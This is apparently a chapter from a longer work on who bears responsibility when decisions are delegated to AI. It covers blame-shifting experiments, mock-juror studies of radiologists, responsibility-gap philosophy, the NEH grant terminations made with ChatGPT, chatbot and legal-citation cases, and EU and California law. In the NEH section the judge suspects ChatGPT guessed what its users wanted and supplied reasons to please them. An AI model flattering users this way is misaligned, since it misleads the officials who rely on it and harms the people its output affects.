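People used others to act selfishly on their behalf long before AI. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which people either decided repeatedly how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and often close to nothing. The person who hires can say they did not choose the amount, and the agent can say they were only doing a job.

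A newer experiment suggests that people use ChatGPT in a similar way. In Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, participants divided $10 between themselves and a stranger, and could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the stranger a payment code. About 35% used ChatGPT even though doing so made the experiment much longer, and they gave the stranger significantly less than the other participants did.

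These participants chose for themselves whether to involve ChatGPT, and those who generally cared more about others were more likely to do so than those who were more selfish. People who thought ChatGPT bore more of the responsibility were also more likely to involve it. Tontrup and Sprigman explain that breaking a norm of fairness is more troubling for people who care about others, so they have more to gain from an excuse. That is discouraging for an agency that relies on the conscience of its staff, since the officers most troubled by an unfair refusal may be the ones who most want to share the responsibility for it.

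Much of this is how people ordinarily behave when they delegate to other people. But machines are cheap and always available, can be given goals with a dial, and are less likely to refuse. It also seems easier to believe that a machine would decide better than a stranger.

### Whether observers accept the excuse

Delegating a decision to another person can be a good way to avoid punishment. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put people in groups of four to divide 20 points. The first player could give everyone five points, keep nine and give the second player nine, leaving one each for the other two, or let the second player decide. One of the other two players could then give up a point to deduct up to seven points from the rest of the group.

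When the second player made the unfair choice, punishers mainly punished that player and barely punished the first. First players seem to have expected this, since they delegated three times as often when punishment was possible as when it wasn't. In a ten-round version, punishers never learned to hold the first player responsible, and first players delegated increasingly often.

In another version, the first player could leave the choice to a die, which had a 40% chance of producing the unfair division. Using the die shifted some blame away from the first player, but less than handing the choice to a person did. A language model falls between the two. It has no stake in the outcome, like the die, but it weighs evidence and gives reasons as a person would.

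Oexl (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, found that people could deflect punishment onto a go-between who had only two unfair options to choose from, but not onto one who merely started a random draw. The first go-between resembles the operator in a moral crumple zone, who is punished for a result that he or she could barely influence. Using a go-between can also backfire. When a spokesperson announced an unfair decision in an experiment by Garofalo and Rott, in *Shifting blame?*, recipients punished both the spokesperson and the decision-maker more, because of how the spokespeople delivered the news.

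*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) tested how well AI advice works as an excuse. Participants chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a climate charity. Some first read advice, written by a person or by GPT-4, to be selfish or generous. Another 633 people, representative of the US population, then judged these choices and could spend up to 20 points of their own on punishment. Each point they spent took three from the decision-maker. The table shows the average amount they spent punishing those who kept everything.

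| Advice before the selfish choice | From a person | From GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Be selfish | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Be generous | 6.21 | 6.03 |

Without any advice, the average punishment was 5.41, so selfish advice reduced it by about a fifth, regardless of who or what wrote the advice. In the care condition, this would put the blame share $s$ at about 0.8, far above the one third at which the officer in the invented example stops ringing the doctor.

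Leib and colleagues also asked the judges to divide responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser, on a scale where 100 meant the adviser was fully responsible. When people followed selfish advice, the judges gave a human adviser 37.8 on average and GPT-4 35.7. This small difference did not change how much the judges paid to punish.

The experiment may understate how well AI works as an excuse. The judges could punish only the decision-maker, whereas Bartling and Fischbacher's participants could also punish the delegate. The decision-makers also took advice and then chose for themselves, so the experiment resembles an officer receiving a recommendation more than an agency letting the model settle a claim. The evidence on full delegation is thinner and mixed. Hüholt and Szech cite a 2021 experiment by Feier and colleagues in which people who had delegated a task that went badly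 received less punishment if the delegate was a machine. They also cite an earlier experiment by Gogoll and Uhl in which observers rewarded people less for delegating to a machine than to a person.

Penalties have been harsher in professional life. Leib and colleagues mention US lawyers who were fined between $1,000 and $15,000 for relying on AI-generated advice.

### Mock jurors and the radiologist

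Doctors already work with AI systems that can contradict them, and patients can sue if things go wrong. In a 2025 study in the journal NEJM AI, more than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who had missed something on a scan, and decided whether the radiologist was liable. In one of the two cases, the radiologist had overlooked bleeding in the brain of a stroke patient. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for that case:

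| What the mock jurors read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleeding too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |

In a study led by Michael Bernstein, jurors judged a radiologist who made the same mistake in every version of the case. Agreeing with a mistaken AI helped the radiologist only a little unless the jurors knew how often the AI was wrong, while disagreeing with a correct one hurt the radiologist a lot. Bernstein thinks people tend to regard AI as magic that never errs. He says that learning about its errors also made jurors more sympathetic to radiologists who contradicted it.

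The jurors' anger at the radiologist who overruled the AI may be fair. Someone who dismisses a warning may deserve more blame than someone who never received one. Leib and colleagues found a similar pattern with a human adviser. People punished selfish choices most when those choices came after advice to be generous.

When the radiologist read the scan also affected how jurors assigned blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, published in March 2026, reports a follow-up in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who wrongly dismissed a correct AI warning. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, nearly 75% of jurors found a failure in the duty of care. Only 53% did when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. The patient was no better off, but the jurors could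 see that the radiologist had formed an independent opinion and then reconsidered it.

An earlier experiment also suggests that doctors can follow AI advice fairly safely, legally speaking. In the March 2020 study reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2,000 US adults judged a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on the dose of a chemotherapy drug. According to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*, doctors who follow AI advice to depart from standard treatment are probably safer from lawsuits than many people think.

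All these jurors read a short description on their own. They heard no lawyers or expert witnesses and did not deliberate with other jurors, so real verdicts could differ considerably. The direction of the effect is still worrying because it gives professionals a reason to defer to AI. Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, says that disagreeing with AI has become too risky for radiologists, and that patients undergo unnecessary tests as a result.

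A rough calculation shows how strong this pressure could be. Suppose that the figures carried over to benefit claims, and that an officer wanted only to avoid blame. He has a recommendation from the model and thinks it has a probability $p$ of being right. If he wrongly overrules it, 75% of observers will blame him. If he wrongly follows it, 50% will. Overruling is then the safer choice only if

$$0.75\,p < 0.5\,(1-p)$$

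which means that $p$ must be below 0.4. If he thought that the model had a 45% chance of being right, he would follow it, even though he believed that it was probably wrong.

The radiologist's mistake was always a missed abnormality, but an officer can wrongly refuse or wrongly grant a claim, and people may not notice both errors equally often. The threshold of 0.4 should therefore not be taken literally. Still, any similar gap between the two penalties would push the officer towards agreeing with the model in close cases, where a claimant most needs an independent opinion.

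### Feeling excused and being excused

People who delegate to AI feel less responsible, but those who judge them often blame them only slightly less, or no less, than if they had made the decision themselves. Part of the explanation may be that people judge themselves more leniently than they judge others. Hüholt and Szech cite a 2024 study by Dong and Bocian of joint decisions by a person and an AI, in which participants assigned more responsibility to the AI when the wrongdoing was their own than when it was somebody else's.

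People who delegate and people who judge them also have different information. A participant who turned the dial towards profit could tell himself that the program had chosen the numbers. The judges in Leib and colleagues' study knew exactly what advice the decision-maker had received and what he or she then did. In a benefits office, observers would usually know less, and whether they excused the officer might depend on what the agency's records showed.

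The mismatch harms both the officer and the claimant. If he overestimates how far using the model will excuse him, he will check less than he should. When a refusal turns out to be wrong, he still gets most of the blame, but too late to help her. Bartling and Fischbacher's players learned over ten rounds what they could gain by delegating, but they saw the results of every round. An officer whose mistakes rarely come to light could go for years without learning that nobody would accept the model as an excuse.

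An agency could correct this belief by telling officers before they decide that it will trace each outcome back to them. Hüholt and Szech propose testing something like this. On its own, though, the warning could make officers more afraid to overrule the model, since observers judge that most harshly. The agency would also have to make carelessly agreeing with the model as risky for officers as mistakenly overruling it, for example by auditing claims where the officer simply accepted the recommendation.

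## Who is responsible, in theory and in law

People who watch a benefits officer follow a model's bad advice still put most of the blame on him. It is less clear whom they should blame when no officer was involved. Suppose the agency lets a model decide disability claims, and the model wrongly refuses the warehouse worker. The officer never saw her file, his managers had seen the model do well in tests, and the developer has never heard of her. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether anyone is responsible in such cases. Courts have found the question easier, mostly because they can attribute a decision to an organisation without deciding what each person in it deserves.

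### The argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias set out the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and know how it will behave.
2. A learning machine acts on what it has learned, and not only on rules that somebody wrote, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict or control it.
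3. So neither of them is responsible for some of what it does.
4. The machine is not responsible either.
5. Some of what it does causes harm for which it seems fitting to hold someone responsible.
6. So there are harms for which someone should be responsible and nobody is.

Matthias thought society could either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that its usual ways of assigning responsibility would not cover them.

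He was mainly concerned with machines that keep learning while in use. A language model's weights stay fixed, so an agency can test the same system that will decide the claims. But nobody wrote a rule telling the model to let a clerk's note outweigh a doctor's letter, and tests cover only the files someone thought to try, so the claim about unpredictability still holds to some degree.

The claim about control and knowledge seems weaker. A driver who speeds past a school cannot know which child will step into the road, but we still hold him responsible because he knew the kind of risk he was taking. Similarly, an agency that expects its model to get 1% of claims wrong cannot excuse itself by saying it didn't know which ones. The gap then covers only harm of a kind that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, after everyone had taken proper care. That is much less than all the harm a model might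 cause, though it may grow as agencies use models for more varied work.

### Denying the gap, filling it or welcoming it

Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that Matthias relies on too rigid an idea of responsibility. Tigard sees responsibility as a flexible set of practices, such as asking for reasons, correcting behaviour and imposing restrictions, and thinks some of these can extend to machines. This plausibly describes what engineers do after a failure. But under this view, as under Masley's reply to the IBM slide, nobody has to justify the refusal to the claimant.

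Peter Königs is more cautious. In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he argues that those who believe in such gaps have not said clearly when they occur or why they would be so bad, though he doesn't try to prove that they never occur. The usual fear is that people will behave worse if nobody is responsible. A legislature could preserve much of the incentive to behave well, even without moral responsibility, by making the agency pay for every wrong refusal, whether or not anyone was at fault.

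Money would not give the warehouse worker an explanation or an apology. Trystan Goetze's defence of the IBM slide also relied on her need for someone to answer for the error. In *Mind the Gap* (2022), Goetze argues that people who build autonomous systems should take responsibility for the harm these systems do, even when the builders aren't to blame. He calls their connection to the harm moral entanglement. Similarly, parents whose child breaks a neighbour's window may have done nothing wrong, but we would think badly of them if they just said so and took no responsibility.

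In *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), Maximilian Kiener asks whether a person can close the gap simply by declaring that they take responsibility, much as they can give permission by saying yes. He thinks people can make themselves answerable in this way, even after the harm has happened, so that others are entitled to demand an explanation and a response from them. He rejects the idea that people can also make themselves deserve blame and punishment this way.

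Kiener's proposal suits a public agency well, since an agency could name an official who answers for everything its model decides. But someone has to volunteer or be appointed, and managers may find it convenient to choose a junior officer with no say over the model. The official also needs to know enough to explain the model's decisions, and taking responsibility for a decision does not reveal what caused it. An official who can only repeat the model's own explanation adds little to it.

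John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some responsibility gaps are welcome. He points out that people often face choices in which every option wrongs or fails somebody, such as which of two patients gets the last bed. Making these choices is painful, and having to answer for them can be unfair. A machine could make some of them and spare people some of that pain and unfairness. The participants who handed a choice between two groups of children to an AI system evidently wanted such relief.

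The argument works best where there is no right answer. The warehouse worker is not competing with another claimant for one pension, and if she meets the legal test, refusing her is a mistake. In practice, the officer also gets to describe the choice, and late on a Friday afternoon a close claim can feel like a tragic choice when it only needs two more hours of reading.

### Many hands, laundering and the crumple zone

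Responsibility can also be hard to locate when many people share it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed this "problem of many hands" in 1996 as one of four barriers to accountability in computing. Singhal (2026) applies it to language models in *The Conscience Fallacy*. The people who wrote the training data, those who ranked the model's outputs and those who drafted the developer's principles all contribute to each refusal, and training merges their contributions into one set of weights. A flaw in a ranking guideline can then affect every organisation that uses the model.

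At the benefits agency, the people involved also include those who wrote the system prompt, chose the supplier and decided which claims needed a second look. Each may have made a small mistake. Better records and clearly assigned duties would do much to solve this problem of many hands, but Matthias's responsibility gap would remain even if we knew everything these people did.

Sometimes one person is in charge of a decision and uses the machine to hide it. Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call this agency laundering in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019). By attributing a morally suspect decision to an algorithm, people distance themselves from it and make it harder for others to demand an account. A manager does this if he tells a model to keep spending down and later tells a journalist that "the system" assesses each claim objectively. Even if the model was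 unpredictable, this is still laundering, because he got the result he asked for.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame can fall on someone who had too little control. She compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both, attention settled on the people at the controls, although the design of the automation had contributed to their confusion. An officer with ninety seconds to approve each refusal is in much the same position, because his name is on the decision and he is close enough to it to look guilty.

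Singhal claims that the model itself can now play this part, so that people blame it instead of the institutions behind it. When a company or regulator says that a model "went rogue", attention shifts from the people who trained it, set its limits and gave it a task to the model itself. He finds the same pattern in safety rules. California law, for example, counts certain deception by a model against its developer as a critical safety incident, but the definition doesn't mention whoever configured or prompted the model.

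A model would make a very good shield against blame, since it can't complain to a newspaper or call a witness. But Singhal limits this claim to how people explain failures, "if not in law", and acknowledges that the same rules put duties on developers and deployers. The experiments on blame also give some reason to doubt it, though blaming a model may work better when outsiders know little about who did what. In 2026 the US government tried something close to this in a court that had thousands of pages of evidence.

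### The humanities grants case

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds research, museums, archives and teaching. In early April 2025, officials ended more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations and individual grantees sued. Judge Colleen McMahon ruled the mass termination unlawful on 7 May 2026, in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*.

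The officials who ran it, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created to cut spending. Neither had experience awarding grants or judging work in the humanities. Executive orders had required agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), and NEH staff had already rated grants for their connection to DEI and related subjects. To find more grants to cut, Fox turned to those the staff had marked as not applicable.

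He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to start with yes or no and give a brief explanation, all in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and he admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications. McMahon's opinion lists many of the results, including these:

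| Grant | ChatGPT's reason for connecting it to DEI |
|---|---|
| Digitising Boston Pops radio concerts from 1958 to 1979 | Sharing historical recordings spreads cultural heritage |
| An edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome | It adds to the understanding of Roman history and law |
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany | It celebrates Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
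| A history of how plastics spread through American cities | The plastics industry influenced city officials |
| A documentary on Jewish women's slave labour in the Holocaust | It covers gender-based violence and marginalised voices |

McMahon would not have been surprised if ChatGPT had guessed what its users wanted and supplied reasons to please them. That may be so, but the question alone could explain many of the answers. Almost any work in the humanities relates "at all" to culture or identity, and a model given an undefined term has no basis for applying it more narrowly.

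Michael McDonald, the acting chairman of NEH, had the legal authority over the grants. Nobody told him that ChatGPT had produced the reasons on the list. He asked Fox to spare the grants whose stated reasons showed no DEI component, but conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff then wrote the termination letters, typed McDonald's signature under them and sent them from addresses outside the agency. About 1,477 grants were listed for cancellation, and only about 40 awarded under the previous president remained.

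One version of the letter said that the grant no longer served the agency's priorities, failed to comply with its terms, and had to end because NEH was redirecting money towards the President's agenda. It gave none of ChatGPT's reasons. The letter invited people with urgent questions to write to McDonald, but he had not made the decision and did not know how others had made it. He could easily have become a moral crumple zone, although he had agreed to the use of his name. McMahon called McDonald's name a "fig leaf" and treated DOGE as the real decision-maker.

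McMahon read the government's brief as arguing that if anyone had sorted the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT, not the government. She compared this to the comedian Flip Wilson's line "The devil made me do it", and rejected it because officials had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers as their own. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name a case in which he had disagreed with one and kept the grant. She concluded that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument". She added that lawyers punished for citing cases invented by AI could have offered the same excuse, but most had accepted their punishment. Fox had also testified that he agreed with ChatGPT about the documentary.

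The use of AI was only one part of the ruling. McMahon found that the terminations violated the First Amendment by penalising grantees for viewpoints that officials associated with DEI and for their connection to the previous administration. She also found that the terminations violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to end NEH grants. That last finding would have stood even if Fox had read every application himself. According to the opinion, 1,057 grants were ended solely because they had been labelled as DEI, but ChatGPT did not produce all of those labels, since officials also used keyword searches and staff ratings.

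The case was also easier than many that will follow, because people had chosen the unlawful criterion and typed it into the prompt. If an agency instead told a model to apply the benefit rules fairly, and the model turned out to refuse members of one religion more often, the chosen-instrument reasoning would still make those refusals the agency's own. But to prove an equal protection violation in the United States, claimants generally have to show that officials intended to discriminate, and here perhaps nobody did. The claim would then fail for lack of intent, which is a legal form of Matthias's gap, unless a statute prohibited the unequal results themselves.

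Automation helped the plaintiffs on another point. To sue as a group, people must show that their claims depend on a common question. That is hard when many local managers have used their own discretion, and the US Supreme Court rejected a huge discrimination suit against Walmart in 2011 partly for this reason. The grantees had all gone through one centralised process, so McMahon could rule on about 1,400 terminations together. It didn't matter whether ChatGPT had described any particular grant correctly. A claimant refused by a model may have the same advantage over one refused by a careless officer, if she can find out that others were refused in the same way.

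McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices and barred it from repeating the terminations on similar grounds. She awarded no damages and did not order immediate payment of the grants. The plaintiffs had sued the officials in their official capacities, so the judgment imposes no personal penalty on Fox or Cavanaugh. It holds the right institution responsible, but does much less to create a personal stake that might have led either of them to read an application.

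The government appealed on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* describes the case as still before the federal appeals court in New York. The judgment could therefore change, and a higher court could decide the appeal on jurisdiction or authority without addressing ChatGPT.

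### A chatbot's promise and invented citations

A small Canadian case reached a similar result on much simpler facts. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Another page on the site said the airline did not give the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

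In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that a customer had no reason to trust one page over another. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

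The case is well known, but the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts. Moffatt also had unusually good evidence, because he had kept a screenshot and could point to a page that contradicted it, whereas the warehouse worker would have to show that a judgement about her back was wrong.

Lawyers face a stricter rule, because they personally vouch for what they file. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and it gave him court decisions that did not exist. A colleague signed the filing without checking them. Judge Kevin Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He fined both lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000, largely because they had stood by the cases after the court questioned them.

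Penalties have not stopped people from filing AI-invented material in court. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who keeps a public database of court decisions about such material, had recorded more than 1,000 by the spring of 2026. Many involve people without a lawyer, and not all ended in a sanction. We can infer little from the total about how often lawyers check their citations, because nobody counts the filings in which they did. But the decisions do show that some lawyers fail to look up a case even when they have to sign the filing, hold a professional licence and face an opponent with reason to look for mistakes. These errors are among the easiest to catch, since anyone can search for a citation and find that it isn't there.

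### What statutes add

Courts decide who is responsible for a decision after it has caused harm. Legislatures can restrict delegation in advance, give people a right to an explanation, or rule out particular excuses.

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

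Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a company could try to avoid it by having a person approve whatever the software proposes. European data protection authorities have said that token involvement does not count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. The EU's Court of Justice went further in the *SCHUFA* ruling of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a woman's credit score, and a bank refused her a loan. SCHUFA said that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the woman could have faced a bank that was unable to explain the score and a credit agency that denied making the decision.

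A supplier whose model recommends refusals to a benefits agency could be in SCHUFA's position if officers nearly always follow its recommendations. In a February 2025 case about the Austrian branch of Dun & Bradstreet, the same court held that people can demand an intelligible account of how the system used their data to reach the result, and that a formula alone is not enough. Such an account may be hard to give honestly for a language model, because a model's stated reasons often leave out what influenced it.

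The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. It classes as high-risk the AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Article 14 requires the developer to design such a system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 86 lets a person seriously affected by a decision ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

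The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments agreed that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter from the postponed rules but depends on their definition of high-risk systems, so lawyers could reasonably disagree about how useful it is before those rules apply.

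California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars the excuse that failed in the humanities case. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a civil case by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The statute doesn't make any of them automatically liable. Defendants can still dispute that they caused the harm or could have foreseen it, and can argue that somebody else was at fault. A claimant who alleges negligence must still prove it. AB 316 therefore prevents agency laundering better than it closes Matthias's gap. If a model fails in a way that no careful agency would have anticipated, the agency can't use the AI's autonomy as a defense, but it can argue, sometimes correctly, that nobody could have foreseen the failure.

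### How liability gives the deployer a stake

A model loses nothing when it wrongly refuses a claim, but the organisation that deploys it may have to pay, which in principle gives it a reason to test the model, keep records and have people check doubtful cases. The strength of this incentive depends on how much of the harm the deployer has to pay for. The invented agency's model wrongly refuses 500 claims a year. If each claim is worth 20,000, the agency should have paid 10 million. If 100 of the errors come to light and half of those claimants can prove their case, it pays 1 million and keeps 9 million. A check that prevented every error would then cost the agency an extra 9 million a year in benefits, plus the cost of the check itself.

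Ordering the agency to pay what it owed therefore does not deter it. If it has a one-in-ten chance of having to pay for each error, it would have to pay ten times the claimant's loss before carelessness stopped being profitable, and compensation is rarely that high. Many agencies do care about paying people what they are due, and a scandal could harm them far more than paying the claims, but the financial incentive alone favours carelessness. The same is true of a private insurer that refuses valid claims, but less so of a hospital or a carmaker, which gains nothing from the injury itself.

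Errors stay hidden partly because each person sees only their own decision letter. Someone would have to compare many decisions to notice, for example, that results change with an applicant's religion, and the organisation that can most easily do this is also the one that would have to pay for the errors.

Even a person who suspects an error may lack the evidence. In the humanities case, the government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of how it had chosen the grants, and none of them mentioned ChatGPT. It produced about 3,700 more, which described the keyword searches and the use of AI, only after McMahon ordered further disclosure. The grantees had the support of national associations and experienced lawyers. A woman appealing against the loss of a disability pension would probably have neither, and a court order could not recover any prompts that had not been saved.

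The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is meant to help claimants with evidence. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. If a company refuses, or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume that the product was defective. But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. A wrongly refused pension is a purely financial loss, so the warehouse worker could not use the directive to recover hers. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025.

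Contracts can move the cost away from whoever could have prevented the harm. Software suppliers commonly cap their liability to a customer, often at about a year's fees. If the invented agency must pay 1 million for harm caused by a fault in the model, but its contract caps the supplier's share at 100,000, the supplier has little financial reason to find the fault, and the agency may be unable to. The contract does not bind the claimant, but she can sue the supplier only if the law gives her a claim against it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a rejected job applicant could pursue discrimination claims against the company whose software had screened him, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. The ruling did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

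Insurance can strengthen or remove a deployer's incentive to be careful. An insurer that expects to pay for a model's mistakes has a reason to ask how the deployer tested the model, and to charge less if the deployer audits the model's decisions. Some specialist insurers have started to offer cover for AI failures on this basis. But if an insurer charges everyone the same premium and pays every loss in full, the deployer no longer gains by being careful. Insurers usually address this by having the policyholder bear part of each loss.

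Many insurers would rather not cover these losses. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026, and several large insurers have sought approval for their own exclusions. They worry that one fault in a model can produce thousands of claims at once, although the same repetition makes its errors easier to trace. Insurers can absorb many unrelated losses far more easily than a single mistake repeated across all their customers.

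An exclusion leaves the whole loss with the deployer, which should make a deployer that can pay more careful. A small company that could not pay has less to fear, because the most it can lose is the business. The people it harmed would win in court but collect very little.

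## What the people affected can trust

A court may eventually hold the benefits agency responsible, but the warehouse worker has to decide much sooner how to respond to her refusal letter. She could accept it, spend months on an appeal, or go back to her doctor for more evidence. She can't see how her file was assessed, so her choice depends largely on whom or what she trusts.

### Disappointed or let down

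Nobody can guard everything they care about, so people often have to leave some of it in others' care. Annette Baier began *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) with this observation, and philosophers still use her distinction between trusting someone and merely relying on them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, disappointment is the right response when someone we only relied on fails us, whereas someone we trusted can betray us. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that Baier put it more mildly, writing that trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down". Most later philosophers ignored the second possibility. A benefits officer who skims a claimant's file, for example, has let her down, though he hasn't betrayed her as a friend could.

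Katherine Hawley used commitment to explain the difference between trust and reliance. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses her example of someone who counts on a friend to bring lunch. This is only reliance if the friend never made any commitment. But if the two have made plans to eat together and the friend doesn't bring lunch, the person may fairly expect an apology.

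By this standard, a model can fail to do what the claimant expects, but it can't betray her trust. It may write that it will consider all her evidence, but it has no memory of saying so once the session ends. The agency can make and keep that promise, and it breaks the promise if its software cuts off her doctor's letter before the model can read it. She may therefore be able to trust the agency even if she can only rely on its model.

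The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *How to trust intelligently* (2013), calls the aim of having more trust "stupid", since sensible people want to trust those who are reliable, competent and honest in the matter at hand, and to distrust the rest. The people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, whom O'Neill mentions in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'*, trusted too much. The claimant loses her pension without appealing if she trusts a careless agency, but she may spend months on a hopeless appeal if she distrusts a careful one.

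O'Neill says in Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor* that misplaced trust can be valuable to people who want to dupe others. An agency that saves money on every wrong refusal also benefits from misplaced trust, because claimants who trust it too much won't appeal. A good audit can show whether the agency deserves trust, but the claimant can't check the auditor either. O'Neill accepts, in a lecture on the University of Cambridge website, that every safeguard eventually rests on trust because no guarantee is complete.

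### Susienka's argument from dignity

Suppose that the audit is sound and the model decides exactly as a good officer would. The philosopher Christine Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that the claimant could still have lost something. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Judges, doctors and fellow citizens have duties towards the particular people whose lives they decide about.
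2. When the stakes are high, these duties include recognition respect, which everyone deserves simply as a human moral agent.
3. Showing this respect requires someone to "bear the moral weight", meaning to endorse the decision as their own while appreciating what it will do to this person's life.
4. An AI system cannot do this, and a person who only reports its output does not do it.
5. So handing over such a decision degrades the dignity of the person it affects, even if the system reaches the same conclusion as human experts.

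Susienka also thinks that delegation degrades the people who delegate. Applying a rule to a real person keeps open the question of whether the rule is good. An officer who has to refuse one claimant after another because their conditions vary from day to day may start to doubt the rule and say so. If a model writes the refusals, perhaps nobody will start to doubt it.

In support of the fourth premise, Susienka says that AI lacks self-consciousness, emotion and the vulnerability that people share. Another complaint is that AI judges people by statistics about others like them, when each person deserves to be judged on their own case. This is a fair criticism of a score based on someone's postcode, but it is weaker against a language model that reads the claimant's own medical letters. The officer also generalises from people he has seen before. A patient has good reason to ask how often an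 operation succeeds, so Susienka goes too far in saying that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability.

The third premise is harder to assess. If a claimant could receive the same refusal letter from a model or from an officer who lay awake over the decision, she couldn't tell which had sent it, so the officer's concern would make no difference to her experience. His concern might still matter, just as people want their friends to be loyal even when they would never discover a betrayal. But the premise also counts against an officer who approves a refusal in ninety seconds, because he doesn't bear the weight of the decision either. If Susienka is right, claimants need human officers who have enough time to think about them.

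In *Trustworthiness and Responsibility as the Key Issues of the AI Application* (2025), Elena Trufanova reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. She argues that only people should decide matters of life, well-being and freedom, partly because human experience helps an expert notice features of a case that a machine would miss. Better models could refute that claim about what machines miss, but Susienka's argument would hold even if models were perfect.

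### When the human service is slow, biased or absent

Suppose an officer would take fourteen months to decide a claim and a model would take a day. Fourteen months without an income also damages a person's dignity, and probably nobody is morally responsible for the delay, because nobody decided to impose it. Susienka concedes that AI may sometimes be better than a delayed decision, but worries that using it this way gives institutions less reason to hire and train people. An agency with a fixed budget could easily end up hiring and training fewer officers, making the queue for one longer every year.

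Susienka concedes more on bias, and would not stop people from choosing an AI judge if, for example, their country had a history of treating people like them unfairly. This suggests that claimants can waive the right to a human decision. But they can waive it only for themselves, and the damage that Susienka expects to officers and citizens would remain. The choice is also not very free if a model would decide tomorrow and an officer would take fourteen months.

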